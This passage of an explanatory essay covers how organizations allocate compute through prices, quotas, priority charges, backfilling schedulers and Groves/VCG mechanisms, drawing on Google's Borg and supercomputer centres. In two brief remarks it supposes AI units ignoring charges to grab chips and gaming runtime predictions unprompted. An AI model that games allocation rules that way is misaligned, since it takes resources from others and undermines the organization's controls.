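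The need for coordination makes the benefit to the centre change even more sharply with quantity. Weitzman gives the example of a specialized ball bearing that a large organization makes for itself. If too few arrive, machines and materials along the production line stand idle, and if too many arrive, the surplus sits in storage. He thought this favoured setting quantities rather than prices inside large organizations, and he was struck by how rarely companies used internal prices to run themselves. Ford and General Motors had tried it on a small scale about ten years earlier and gone back to ordinary planning.

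A price works better when there are many units, because their shocks partly cancel. Suppose the single unit in the right-hand column is replaced with ten units a tenth of its size, each with its own independent shock of 2 dollars. Each unit buys only two chips more or fewer, and usually some buy more while others buy fewer. The price now beats the quotas by 17 dollars an hour, whereas with one large unit it lost by 10. If all ten units have good and bad weeks together, the price again loses by 10 dollars an hour.

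### Dividing a fixed stock

When a centre has a fixed stock, the total is a quantity whether the centre divides it by a price or by quotas. The large *d* therefore doesn't settle which of the two the centre should use to divide it. If the centre uses a price, that price has to be able to move.

Suppose units X and Y share 100 chips. The 50th chip is worth 6 dollars an hour to each unit on average, *b* is again 0.10, and each unit has its own shock of 2 dollars up or down. The table compares a fixed price and a clearing price with quotas of 50 chips each.

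| Demand | Gain from a fixed price of 6 (dollars an hour) | Clearing price (dollars) | Gain from the clearing price (dollars an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X strong, Y weak | 40 | 6 | 40 |
| X weak, Y strong | 40 | 6 | 40 |
| Both strong | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Both weak | −200 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | −30 | | 20 |

When only one unit is busy, both the fixed price and the clearing price move 20 chips to it. When demand is weak in both units, the fixed price leaves 40 chips idle. When demand is strong in both, the units ask for 140 chips at the fixed price and the centre has to ration them, which the table assumes it does by giving each unit 50. The clearing price falls or rises until the units ask for exactly 100 chips.

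For *n* units with the same slope, whose shocks have correlation *r*, the clearing price beats fixed quotas by (*n* − 1) × var(*e*) × (1 − *r*)/(2*b*) on average. This advantage is never negative, and it doesn't depend on *d* because the total doesn't change. Weitzman reached the same view in a footnote, where he said that if the fixed supply is known, the centre does better to hand out ration tickets and let people resell them than to set either prices or quantities. He also recognized that his comparison no longer matters if the centre can adjust continually and everyone responds immediately. A market that clears every minute, like Google's, comes close to meeting those conditions for allocating chips, but not for decisions such as rewriting software for a new type of chip.

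The case for trading assumes that the organization can simply add up what its units produce. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that this assumption matters, because tradable quantities are never the most efficient instrument when the regulated goods are complements. If X trains a model and Y tests it, a market that moves Y's chips to X may leave the organization with a model it can't release.

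### Quotas with a price at each end

With a single unit, the centre can get the ideal adjustment by charging a price that rises with use. If it charges *c* + *dq* for each successive chip, the unit faces the organization's true cost. In the right-hand column of the first table, the unit would take 48 chips in a good week and 32 in a bad one, for a gain of 8 dollars an hour over the quota.

Weitzman's *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978) extends this comparison to several divisions of one organization. With linear slopes, the best rule that depends only on a division's own output combines a price with a penalty that grows with the square of the output's distance from a target. If the shocks are independent, the weight on the penalty is the centre's own slope, *d*. The best rule therefore usually lies between a pure price and a pure quota.

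Units that miss their targets by different amounts pay different prices for their last chip, so some chips go to units that value them less than others would. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) describes a way to avoid this that Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed in 1976. The regulator issues a fixed number of tradable pollution licences. Firms pay a penalty for each unit of pollution beyond their licences and collect a smaller refund for each licence they don't use. Trading gives every firm the same marginal price, which can't rise above the penalty or fall below the refund.

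For X and Y, suppose the centre can rent extra chips outside for 7 dollars and rent out spare ones for 5. It gives each unit a tradable quota of 50 chips, charges 7 dollars for each extra chip it supplies and refunds 5 for each chip returned. When only one unit is busy, they trade at 6 dollars as before. When both are busy, the price is capped at 7 dollars and each uses 60 chips. When neither is busy, they return 20 chips between them. In each of these last two cases, the organization gains 10 dollars an hour over fixed quotas, which raises the average gain from 20 dollars an hour to 25.

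More price steps can do better still. For example, the centre might rent ten chips at 7 dollars and another ten at 8. *Quantities with Prices* recommends this kind of supply schedule for pollution permits. It uses simulations and laboratory experiments to study a permit supply that responds to price, and finds that such a supply is more efficient than a fixed price or a fixed quantity.

If the centre has no reserve and can't rent chips, however, it can charge the penalty price of 7 dollars for a 101st chip but can't deliver one. Choosing the two prices well is also hard. Kennedy and colleagues point out that the regulator generally has to know how the firms' actual costs are distributed, which is much of the information it lacked in the first place. Christiansen and Smith (2013) note in *Emissions Taxes and Abatement Regulation under Uncertainty* that a permit market may have too few participants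 to stay competitive, and this may well be true of a market with three large divisions.

### Reserved chips and a spot market

In computing, mixed schemes usually combine reserved capacity with a spot market. A unit has some guaranteed chips and can buy more at the current price, but it may lose the extra chips at short notice. Training suits the spot market better than answering customers' queries does, because a training run can survive an interruption.

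Google's internal market has a version of this. Some business units own chips from earlier purchases, which cost them nothing to use, and they buy the rest from a shared pool with credits. Sivan and colleagues explain that each business unit charges its own teams a blended price, set so that it breaks even:

internal price = market price × chips bought/(chips owned + chips bought)

A business unit that owns 60 chips and buys 20 at 6 credits therefore charges its teams 1.50 credits a chip, which recovers the 120 credits it spent. But this price is too low, because a team will run work worth 2 credits a chip while another business unit would pay 6 for the same chip. If the unit buys nothing, its internal price is zero, and the formula has no refund for owned chips left idle.

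The centre could correct this without taking anything from the owner. It would charge the market price of 6 credits for each of the 80 chips, 480 in total, and pay the business unit 360 for the 60 it owns. The net bill would still be 120, but every team would face a price of 6. Sivan and colleagues say they support owned chips for "legacy reasons", and a unit that has paid for its chips may not want them priced at all.

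Units may also want the flexibility to save credits for a busier week. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices or Quantities Can Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, studied a simple model in which firms learn their future costs two periods before the regulator does. But in that model, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always did better than permits that firms could save and borrow. Saving compute credits has a further problem, because the unused chip-hours can't be saved with them.

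### Curves, correlated shocks and dishonest units

The formula assumes that the curves are straight lines and that shocks shift the unit's whole value curve up or down by the same amount. *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty* (1984) identifies these as key assumptions and instead uses curves estimated from data and errors that grow in proportion to costs. The first assumption often fails for compute, because a job that needs 64 chips may get nothing done with 63.

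Even when the lines are straight, a correlation between the unit's need for chips and their cost to the rest of the organization can reverse which is better, a price or a quota. For example, a product launch might send the research teams into a rush just as customers start to need the same chips. In the left-hand column of the first table, suppose the cost of a chip rises by 1 dollar in the unit's good weeks and falls by 1 dollar in its bad ones. The price then leads the unit to take 20 more chips when they are most needed elsewhere, and instead of beating the quota by 10 dollars an hour, the price does worse by 10.

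The centre may not know whether such a correlation exists. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator who knows the average benefit of cutting pollution and the range of likely costs, but not how the two are correlated. The regulator can use any payment schedule and chooses the one with the best worst-case outcome. The marginal benefit is constant in this model, so Weitzman's formula would always favour a price, but the best policy is a fixed quantity. A flat price is best if the regulator knows that cuts tend to be cheap when they are valuable. Planning for the worst case seems too cautious for a centre that could estimate the correlation from years of usage logs. It makes more sense for a new kind of unit with no history.

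The derivation also assumes that the centre knows *a*, the unit's average need, which it normally learns by asking the unit. As before, the unit gains by overstating *a* under a free quota and by understating it under a price. In the left-hand column, overstating *a* by 3 dollars raises the quota from 40 chips to 60 and costs the organization 30 dollars an hour. Understating it by 3 dollars lowers the price from 6 dollars to 5, so the unit takes 50 chips, which costs the organization 7.50 dollars an hour. In general, a lie of a given size moves *d*/*b* times as many chips under a price as under a quota, so the condition that makes a price better when units are honest also makes it less vulnerable to this kind of lie.

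A clearing price doesn't require the centre to know *a*, but a large unit such as X can still lower it by understating its demand. Sivan and colleagues assume in their proofs that no team can move the price much.

Finally, for a price to work, the unit has to care about it. At a price of 6 dollars, a unit that counts charges in full takes 40 chips. One that counts each dollar of charges as only 50 cents takes 70, and an AI agent that gives charges no weight takes 100. A quota would hold all three to 40.

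## Do users tell a job scheduler the truth?

A unit with a quota, or with credits to buy chips, still has to get its jobs run. The users who submit those jobs tell the scheduler how urgent each one is and how long it will take, and the scheduler can't check either claim in advance.

### Free priority

Many schedulers keep a separate queue for urgent jobs and serve it first. For example, a machine might finish an average of ten jobs an hour while eight arrive at random each hour. An hour's delay costs users 40 dollars for each of the two urgent jobs and 8 dollars for each of the other six. The machine never interrupts a job once it has started.

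If the machine takes jobs in order of arrival, each waits 24 minutes on average before it starts, and the waiting costs 51.20 dollars an hour in total. If urgent jobs go first, the average waits are

urgent: *W*₀/(1 − *ρ*₁)

ordinary: *W*₀/((1 − *ρ*₁) × (1 − *ρ*))

where *W*₀ is the average time until the job now running finishes (4.8 minutes, counting the times when the machine is free), *ρ*₁ is the fraction of machine time that urgent jobs take up (0.2), and *ρ* is the fraction that all jobs take up (0.8). Urgent jobs now wait 6 minutes and ordinary ones 30, and the cost of waiting falls to 32 dollars an hour.

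If priority is free, an ordinary user can cut the wait from 30 minutes to 6 by calling the job urgent, a saving worth 3.20 dollars to them. Once every user does this, everyone waits 24 minutes again and the label no longer shows which jobs are urgent. A user who stays honest then waits two hours on average, because nearly every new job goes ahead of theirs. This gives even people who dislike exaggerating a strong reason to do it.

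### Charging each class for the delay it causes

Mendelson and Whang (1990), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, derived prices that remove this temptation. Their title refers to the standard model of a single machine with random arrivals and random running times. Mendelson had already proposed charging each job for the delay it causes to everyone else. With two classes, a job has to pay for the delay it causes in both. The price of an urgent job is

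*p*₁ = *v*₁ × *λ*₁ × ∂*W*₁/∂*λ*₁ + *v*₂ × *λ*₂ × ∂*W*₂/∂*λ*₁

where *v* is again the cost of an hour's delay, *λ* the arrivals an hour and *W* a job's average time including its wait. The numbers 1 and 2 stand for urgent and ordinary jobs. The price of an ordinary job has the same form, with the effect of one more ordinary job an hour in place of one more urgent job.

| One more job an hour | Delay cost to urgent jobs (dollars) | Delay cost to ordinary jobs (dollars) | Price (dollars) |
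|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 15 | 16 |

Ordinary jobs still delay urgent users a little, because an urgent job that arrives while an ordinary one is running may have to wait for it to finish.

Priority now costs an extra 4 dollars. It would save an ordinary user 24 minutes, worth 3.20 dollars, so they don't buy it. An urgent user values the same 24 minutes at 16 dollars and does buy it. With these arrival rates, the prices separate the two groups whenever an urgent job's delay cost is higher than an ordinary job's. They also keep out jobs that aren't worth running. An ordinary job takes 36 minutes from submission to finish, which costs its user 4.80 dollars on top of the price, so the user submits it only if the result is worth more than 20.80 dollars. Mendelson and Whang proved that under such prices, self-interested users choose both the number of jobs and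 the priorities that are best for the whole system.

The margin is narrow, however. A manager who treats a dollar of charges as worth less than 80 cents will pay the 4 dollars and claim urgency for ordinary work. The centre also has to know roughly how many jobs of each kind arrive and what delay costs them, though it doesn't need to know which kind a given job is. When jobs differ in length, the charge also has to rise with running time, because a long job holds up more people. *Optimal incentive-compatible pricing for M/G/1 queues* (2003) extends the results to running times that follow any distribution and differ between kinds of job.

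### Overbuying at Google

Google has long charged its own teams for priority. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Borg, the software that places the company's jobs on its machines. Every job has a priority number, and Borg will stop a low-priority job to make room for a higher-priority one. Teams buy quota at a given priority, typically for some months. For example, a team might buy 20 terabytes of memory at production priority until the end of July. Borg rejects a job on submission if the team doesn't have enough quota for it. High-priority quota costs more than low-priority quota, and Google limits production quota to what its machines can supply.

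Many teams still bought more than they needed in case their product's audience grew. A public service that runs out of machines can lose far more than the price of spare ones, so buying extra may be sensible for the team even when it wastes capacity.

Google responded by overselling quota at low priority. Every user has unlimited quota at the lowest priority, though a job may wait in the queue for lack of machines. Interruptible jobs then use the capacity that cautious teams have bought and left idle, and Borg evicts those jobs when the teams need their machines. Teams still overbuy, but it costs the company less.

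Four years later the gap between reservations and use was still wide. Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020), in *Borg*, analysed records of eight Google clusters from May 2019. Production jobs, for which teams paid the full internal price, used about 30% of the processor time and about 65% of the memory they had reserved. Some of the unused capacity was sensible headroom for busy hours. In total, jobs had reserved more than 100% of the clusters' processors and memory, which worked only because they didn't use it all at once.

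Tirmazi and colleagues also found that much of the work that ran in the free tier in 2011 had moved to a low-priced batch tier by 2019. Users may have been willing to pay a little for higher priority, but Borg had also acquired a separate scheduler for batch jobs by then, which may have contributed to the move.

Borg's users also learned to ask for too little. A job can use more processor time than it requested if its machine isn't busy, and a job with a tiny request fits almost anywhere. Verma and colleagues found that 20% of tasks below production priority requested less than a tenth of a processor core. They explain that users request little for batch jobs so that the jobs are easy to schedule and can then try to run on unused capacity. In a conference talk, Wilkes (2015), who also worked on the Borg paper, showed a chart of resource requests labeled "nice round numbers" and "gaming the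 system".

### Premium queues at supercomputing centres

NERSC, a computing centre for scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, has charged for priority since October 1999, when it introduced premium, regular and low classes. It deducts each job's charge from the project's fixed allocation of node-hours, where a node is one of the machine's servers. NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* gives the current charge as the number of nodes a job uses, times the hours it takes, times a factor that depends on its class.

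| Class | Priority | Charge factor on GPU nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | High | 2, rising to 4 once the project has spent 20% of its allocation on premium jobs |
| Regular | Medium | 1 |
| Preempt | Medium, but NERSC may interrupt the job after two hours | 1 for the first two hours, then 0.25 |
| Overrun | Very low | 0, only for projects that have used up their allocation |

NERSC charges 120 node-hours for a job that needs ten nodes for 12 hours in the regular queue, and 240 or 480 in the premium queue. It also limits premium submissions to five jobs, compared with 5,000 regular ones. The free overrun class resembles Borg's lowest priority. It lets projects that have run out of hours use nodes nobody else wants, and charging nothing for those nodes is about right.

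The higher factor addresses an old problem. In June 2008, premium jobs were charged at twice the regular rate, yet they had made up more than a quarter of the past month's use of Bassi, a NERSC machine. Verdier (2008), in *discussion of premium usage at NUG teleconference today*, told project managers that users had suggested contacting heavy premium users, reminding everyone that the queue was for conferences and urgent deadlines, raising the factor above 2, or charging more once a project passed a threshold such as 10%. Today's rule closely resembles the last suggestion.

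NCAR, the American centre for atmospheric research, charges 1.5 times the regular rate for premium jobs and 0.7 times for economy jobs. NLR, the National Laboratory of the Rockies, charges double for high priority on its Kestrel machine. These multipliers look like rules of thumb, not measured delay costs. In the example with two classes, a factor of 2 would raise the price of an urgent job from 20 dollars to 32. The surcharge of 16 dollars over the regular rate would cancel everything urgent users gain from going first. On Bassi, the same factor was evidently too low to keep the premium queue for rare emergencies. A project that doubts it will use up its allocation also has little reason to mind paying double.

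NERSC charges for every node a job reserves, including idle ones, but only for the hours the job runs. A project therefore uses extra credits if it requests too many nodes, but not if it requests too many hours.

### Filling the gaps

The hours matter because of backfilling, which runs short jobs while a larger one waits. Suppose A's job is using 60 of the centre's 100 chips and has four hours left. B is first in the queue with a job that needs 80 chips, so B has to wait and 40 chips stand idle. C is behind B with a job that needs 30 chips for three hours. If the scheduler starts C's job now, it will finish before A's, without delaying B's.

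The most common version of backfilling, called EASY, works out the earliest time the first waiting job can start and reserves chips for it. A later job may start immediately if it fits on the free chips and will either finish before the reservation begins or use only chips that the first job will leave over. B will leave 20 chips over, so a job on 20 chips could start now however long it takes. C's job needs 30, so it can start now only if it will finish before B's reservation begins.

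The scheduler relies on users to say how long A's and C's jobs will run. If C asks for five hours to be safe, the job no longer fits the gap and 30 chips stay idle for three hours. If C asks for two, the scheduler kills the job at that point to protect B's reservation, an hour before the job would have finished. The designers of such systems expected the threat of killing to make users estimate accurately, since a short request helps a job start early but one that is too short gets it killed.

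Backfilling is worthwhile because it keeps machines busier. Tsafrir, in *Using Inaccurate Estimates Accurately*, cites measurements in which it raised utilization by 10 to 30 percentage points. Current systems still depend on users' estimates of how long their jobs will run. NLR warns users of Kestrel that the scheduler becomes less efficient as these estimates diverge from the actual times.

### What users ask for

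*Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2* (Mu'alem and Feitelson, 2001) compared requested and actual running times for about 175,000 jobs on three supercomputers of the same make, at Cornell, San Diego and Stockholm. Between 4% and 13% of jobs ran for exactly the time requested, nearly all of them because the scheduler killed them when they reached that limit. Among jobs that ran for at least 90 seconds and ended normally, every degree of accuracy was about equally common, so a job was about as likely to use a tenth of its requested time as nine tenths.

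Very short jobs need separate treatment. Between 23% and 33% of jobs ended in under 90 seconds, and many of these had probably crashed on starting. If a user books four hours for a program that crashes immediately, the estimate looks far too high in the log, though it may have been a good one for a successful run.

Users also choose round numbers. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, in *Modeling User Runtime Estimates*, found that only 20 values accounted for about 90% of jobs, and five accounted for half. The maximum a centre allows is always popular. At Cornell, users requested the full 18 hours for 24% of jobs. Requests for the maximum are the worst kind for a backfilling scheduler, because a job with that estimate appears too long for almost any gap. If users requested the maximum for every job, backfilling would nearly stop.

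The maximum can also make users look better informed than they are, because it makes the estimates for long jobs seem accurate. Under an 18-hour limit, a job that runs for 17 hours has to use at least 94% of the time its user requested, even if the user just asked for as much as possible.

### Fear and ignorance

A user may know that a job will take two hours but ask for four in case something goes wrong. Another may have no idea how long the job will take and ask for four because colleagues do. The two requests look the same in the log, but no longer killing jobs that exceed their requested time should only make the first user's requests more accurate.

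Caution alone can produce very large overestimates. Suppose a job takes two hours nine times out of ten and six hours the tenth time. Asking for six hours means a longer wait, which costs the user 10 dollars. Asking for two means a one in ten chance of losing work worth 500 dollars, an average loss of 50 dollars. The user therefore asks for six, and nine jobs in ten use only a third of the time requested. It is hard to call this a lie, because the scheduler uses the number both as a forecast and as the limit after which it may kill the job, and six hours is a sensible limit.

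Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) tried to separate the two causes by asking users of a supercomputer for estimates with no threat to kill their jobs and a tangible reward for accuracy. About half of them gave a better estimate, but average inaccuracy fell only from 61% to 57%, according to Lee's dissertation, *On the user-scheduler relationship in high-performance computing*. Lee takes this as a refutation of the common belief that users typically pad their estimates.

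That is good evidence that most of these users were not hiding an accurate forecast, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have made one. They had worked for years under a system that nearly always accepted a generous round number, so they had little reason to study how long their programs took. One survey with a small prize doesn't change that, though a lasting reward might have taught them something. Still, system administrators who deal with users every day tend to agree that users don't know how long their jobs will take. Hahn (2007), in *scheduler policy design*, a message to other administrators, guessed that about 1% of the 1,800 users at his site could predict a job's behaviour to within 15%.

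Some users whose programs save their progress request a short time so that the job fits into a gap in the schedule, let the scheduler kill it at the limit, and resume from the saved point in their next job. Mu'alem and Feitelson estimated that at most a quarter of the jobs killed at their limit in Stockholm were run this way. These users understate the total time they need, but this doesn't disrupt the schedule because each job stays within the time requested for it.

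### Can bad estimates make a schedule better?

Mu'alem and Feitelson also replayed the three logs in a simulator with every user's estimate doubled. Jobs finished sooner on average, which they called very surprising. Under EASY, the average time from submission to completion fell by 1 to 3%. Under a stricter version, which lets a job move ahead only if it delays no waiting job, it fell by 2 to 11%. Other researchers got similar results, and some concluded that the accuracy of estimates hardly matters.

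In *The Dynamics of Backfilling*, Tsafrir and Feitelson explain why doubling helps. Suppose every stated time is twice the true one. A's job has four hours left but is listed at eight, so the scheduler reserves B's chips for hour 8. At hour 3, it fills the 40 free chips with a job that is listed at five hours and takes two and a half. A's job ends at hour 4, when B could have started if the estimates had been right. But only 60 chips are free and B needs 80, so the scheduler gives the 60 to a job that is listed at four hours and takes two. At hour 5.5, the other 40 chips come free and go to a job that is listed at two and a half hours and takes an hour and a quarter, so B is still waiting at hour 6.

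Each job that slips in has to be shorter than the one before, because hour 8 is getting closer. The scheduler therefore drifts towards running the shortest jobs first, which reduces average waits. If a one-hour job and a ten-hour job arrive together, they finish after 6 hours on average if the short one goes first and after 10.5 if the long one does. But B has to wait longer. In simulations with the San Diego log, up to 5% of jobs delayed the first job in the queue when they started, by up to four hours on average.

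The benefit also has a limit. When Tsafrir and Feitelson multiplied each running time by a random factor and gradually increased the factors, average waits usually fell at first and then rose, because more and more long jobs looked short.

Tsafrir later argued that most research had used the wrong kind of error. When a researcher doubles every running time, a ten-minute job still looks shorter than a ten-hour one, so the scheduler can still identify which jobs will fit in a gap. Real users give both jobs the same round number. If more of them ask for the maximum, there are fewer jobs to backfill and performance gets worse. Lee's dissertation also found that inaccurate estimates did harm, measuring schedules by how much users said they valued getting their results at different times.

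The two sides disagree less than it seems. Doubling real users' estimates tends to improve the averages, even in Tsafrir and Feitelson's own simulations, and so does replacing the estimates with true running times. A centre that wants short jobs to go first can adopt that rule openly and decide how long a large job should have to wait, instead of leaving the wait to chance. The effect doesn't give an individual user a reason to pad, because the gain comes from changing every estimate at once, while a single user who asks for more time has a job that fits into fewer gaps.

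### Predicting running times

If users don't know how long their jobs will take, the centre can estimate it from how long similar jobs took before. Mu'alem and Feitelson tried this with the Cornell log. For each job, they found earlier runs of the same program by the same user on the same number of processors, took the average running time and added one and a half standard deviations for safety. They had earlier runs for 72% of jobs, and the resulting estimates were better than the users' own. But 19% of all jobs ran longer than predicted and would have been killed, so they judged the method unworkable. A bigger margin would have saved more jobs, but it would have made the estimates about as loose as the users'.

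One solution is for the scheduler to use both a predicted runtime and the limit the user set. It plans with the prediction, revises the plan if the job runs longer, and kills the job only at the user's limit. Tsafrir and colleagues report large gains from better predictions, but note that predictions can't simply replace users' figures, because the centre promises not to kill a job before its requested time is up.

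Work from 2026 still allows for predictions that turn out too short. *SafeWall* (2026) predicts a job's running time from scheduler records with a standard machine-learning method, then adds a safety margin that depends on the risk of error. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (2026) uses a more cautious rule, which starts from the time the user requested and cuts it only by a limited amount. The rule also distinguishes jobs that resemble earlier ones from jobs of a kind the system hasn't seen.

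Users' estimates may also contain information that the records lack. *TARE* (2026) found that they are especially valuable for predicting the jobs that use the most resources, though the benefit appears only when researchers evaluate those jobs separately. Someone starting a very large run has more reason than most to work out how long it will take. For a centre whose largest training runs use much of its compute, these predictions matter most.

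A user can try to influence a prediction too, and a rule that starts from the user's request still rewards inflating it. For example, if the centre cuts every request by at most 30%, a user who wants ten hours can ask for a little over 14 and be sure of getting at least ten.

Users can also manipulate a prediction based only on past runs, though it is harder. Under Mu'alem and Feitelson's method, a user could rename a program to lose its history, and the scheduler would then fall back on a generous figure for all jobs. Or the user could run the program a few times on trivial inputs, so that the real job looks short and gets an early slot. This second trick fails if the scheduler kills jobs at the predicted time, because the real job would be cut off, but it works if the scheduler waits for the user's own limit. Waiting protects honest users from bad predictions, but it also removes the penalty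 for a misleading history. The centre could restore a penalty by giving lower priority to users whose jobs repeatedly outlast their predictions. An AI unit that submits hundreds of small jobs a day could find such tricks faster than a person would, even if nobody told it to look for them.

### Autopilot

Google has gone further than most in replacing users' requests with automatic limits. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that sets the processor and memory limits of jobs on Borg. A job that exceeds its memory limit may be killed, so users had been asking for far more than they used. Google charged teams for what they reserved rather than what they used, and every reservation counted against their quota. Rzadca and colleagues write that charges and quotas helped but had "only limited effect", because running short was so much worse than paying for too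 much.

Autopilot measures each job's use and adjusts its limit while it runs. The simpler of its two methods sets the memory limit at a high percentile of recent use, or at the peak for jobs that can't tolerate running out. Each measurement's weight halves every 48 hours, and the system adds a margin of 10 to 15%. The other method tests many possible limits against the job's history. It penalizes each one for the times when use would have exceeded it, for the times when use would have stayed below it, and for changing the limit, then picks the one with the lowest total penalty.

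Rzadca and colleagues measured slack, the fraction of a job's memory limit that it leaves unused, in a sample of 20,000 jobs.

| How the job's memory limit was set | Average slack |
|---|---|
| By people, with a hard limit | 60% |
| By people, with a soft limit | 46% |
| By Autopilot, from recent use | 31% |
| By Autopilot, by testing possible limits | 23% |

Under a soft memory limit, a job may exceed it if its machine has memory to spare. The number of jobs severely affected by running out of memory also fell tenfold, so Autopilot saved memory without taking more risks. By 2020, jobs under its control accounted for more than 48% of the resources used across Google's machines.

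The jobs in the table were not assigned at random, and those that suit automatic limits may have been easier to predict. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. Average slack fell from 75% in the month before to 20% in the month after, and unused memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. This comparison is more convincing because it involves the same jobs, although it leaves out jobs whose switch failed. It covers long-running services that share a machine's memory with others, so it is less certain that the results apply to accelerators, which a training job usually reserves whole.

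Users can still influence the limits Autopilot sets. They can put upper and lower bounds on them, choose the method, and declare how well a job copes with running out of memory. If a team calls its job fragile, Autopilot has to accept that description and base the limit on peak usage instead of a percentile. A program can also hold memory it doesn't need, much as some users of other clusters ran busy loops to keep their machines, and the measurements would count that memory as needed. The team would have to pay for it, though, which gives a team that cares about its bill a reason not to do this.

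Measurement also leaves out what the work is worth, so unit A could keep its chips busy with minor experiments while B went short.

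## Can payments make honest requests the best policy?

A centre can't learn from usage records what a unit's work is worth, and if it asks, the unit has a reason to exaggerate. A *Groves mechanism* is a payment rule that removes this reason by tying each unit's payoff to the total value all units obtain. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed versions of it between 1961 and 1973.

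### How the rule works

The centre asks each unit what any given number of chips would be worth to it, then chooses the division with the highest reported total. For one of the units, let *v*(*x*) be the true value to it of a division *x*, *r*(*x*) the value it reports, and *R*(*x*) the total value that the other units report. The centre sets its payments so that this unit ends up with

*v*(*x*) + *R*(*x*) − *H*

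where *H* can be any amount that depends only on the other units' reports. The unit can't change *H*, so it wants the division that makes *v*(*x*) + *R*(*x*) as large as possible. The centre chooses the division that makes *r*(*x*) + *R*(*x*) as large as possible. If the unit is honest, *r* equals *v*, and the centre makes the very choice the unit would have made for itself. A lie can only lead to the same division or a worse one. This holds even if the other units are lying, because *R* is whatever they reported, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

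Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, derived the rule for a conglomerate, a firm whose subunits are linked only by the decisions of a central head. He proved that honesty is each manager's best policy when the others are honest too. This is a weaker result than showing that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, credits Groves and Martin Loeb with showing that honesty becomes a dominant strategy if the managers can report everything they know.

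### What A, B and C would pay

The centre still has to choose *H*. If it sets *H* at zero, it pays each unit the value that the others obtain: 240 dollars an hour to A, 540 to B and 780 to C. The total is 1,560 dollars an hour, twice the value that the chips produce. The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) rule instead sets each unit's *H* at the most value the others could have obtained if that unit had asked for nothing. Each unit then pays the value that the others lose because of its request.

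| Unit | Value of its chips | Others' value without it | Others' value with it | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 540 | 460 | 240 | 220 | 320 |
| B | 240 | 700 | 540 | 160 | 80 |
| C | 0 | 780 | 780 | 0 | 0 |

Without A, B would use 50 chips and C would use 40, leaving ten idle. So of the 60 chips A receives, ten would otherwise be idle, 40 would go to C, who values them at 4 dollars an hour each, and ten would go to B, who values them at 6 dollars an hour each. Their total value to B and C is 220 dollars an hour.

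If B claims that its chips are worth 10 dollars each, it outranks A and gets all 50 chips it can use, while A drops from 60 chips to 50. B's payment rises from 160 dollars to 250, because the ten chips it takes from A are worth 9 dollars each to A. Those chips are worth only 60 dollars in total to B, so its net gain falls from 80 dollars to 50. The organization's total value also falls by 30 dollars, from 780 to 750, so B bears the entire loss caused by its false claim.

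Understating doesn't help B either. Claiming 4.10 dollars a chip lowered B's bill under a single price, but under VCG B still gets 40 chips for 160 dollars. If B claims less than 4 dollars, C gets the chips and B's net gain drops to zero.

The payment also penalizes padded bookings, if the centre charges for every hour a unit reserves. When A booked its chips for four hours too long, the organization lost 880 dollars. Under VCG, A would pay 220 dollars for each of those extra hours, which adds up to the same 880 dollars.

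Holmstrom proved that only Groves mechanisms both make honesty a dominant strategy and achieve the highest total value, as long as the possible value curves form a connected set without gaps or corners. This condition holds for the set of all curves on which each extra chip adds no more value than the one before. A centre that wants to avoid the drawbacks of Groves mechanisms therefore has to give up some honesty or some value.

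### Evaluating division managers

Groves and Loeb (1979), in *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, turned the rule into a way of evaluating managers. The centre makes its decision as if every report were true, then evaluates each manager on their division's actual profit. If a manager's report changed the decision, the centre subtracts the resulting loss in the other divisions' reported profits. The managers of A, B and C would score 320, 80 and 0, the net gains in the table.

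Divisions don't have to pay each other. Groves suggested treating the result as a "success indicator", a score the firm uses to judge its managers, and saw no reason why the scores should add up to any particular share of the firm's profit.

Firms more often use profit sharing, which pays each manager a fraction of the organization's total profit. It requires much less information, because the centre needs to know only the total. Honesty is also an equilibrium, since when the others are honest, a manager gains nothing by misleading a centre that is maximizing the profit they share. But a manager's best report now depends on what the others do. If B claims 10 dollars a chip and A is honest, the total is 750 dollars an hour. A can restore the full 780 by claiming 11 dollars, so A does better by lying too, provided it can guess how much B has exaggerated.

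Under VCG, A should still report 9 dollars. Ten more chips would be worth 90 dollars to A but would cost it 100, the value B claims for them. VCG therefore keeps A honest but leaves B's lie uncorrected. However, it gives B a much stronger reason not to lie than profit sharing does. If each manager receives 10% of the total profit, B's exaggeration costs its own manager only 3 dollars, and the managers of A and C each lose the same amount.

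Groves and Loeb assumed that managers don't shirk. If managers can shirk, profit sharing has another weakness. With a 10% share, B's manager earns 24 dollars an hour from B's own project, but would still earn 16 dollars from C's work if C had those chips instead. If running B's project takes effort that the manager would pay 10 dollars an hour to avoid, the project is worth only 14 dollars an hour to the manager, who does best to claim that B's chips are worth only 3 dollars each so that C gets them. Cohen and Loeb (1984), in *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, identified this motive and showed that, when there is no uncertainty, managers still have a dominant strategy under a reinterpreted Groves scheme, in which the centre implicitly counts their effort as a cost.

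That doesn't guarantee a good result for the organization. If a manager's bonus is a tenth of the score, 10 dollars' worth of effort matters as much to the manager as 100 dollars of profit. B's project is then worth 140 dollars to its manager instead of 240, and the centre gives the chips to C. A bigger bonus would fix this but would cost more. *Resource Allocation and Firm Scope* (2006) finds a similar conflict. Using a general model of the firm, it argues that merging two firms makes it easier to move resources between them but weakens their managers' incentives to work.

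### Payments that don't balance

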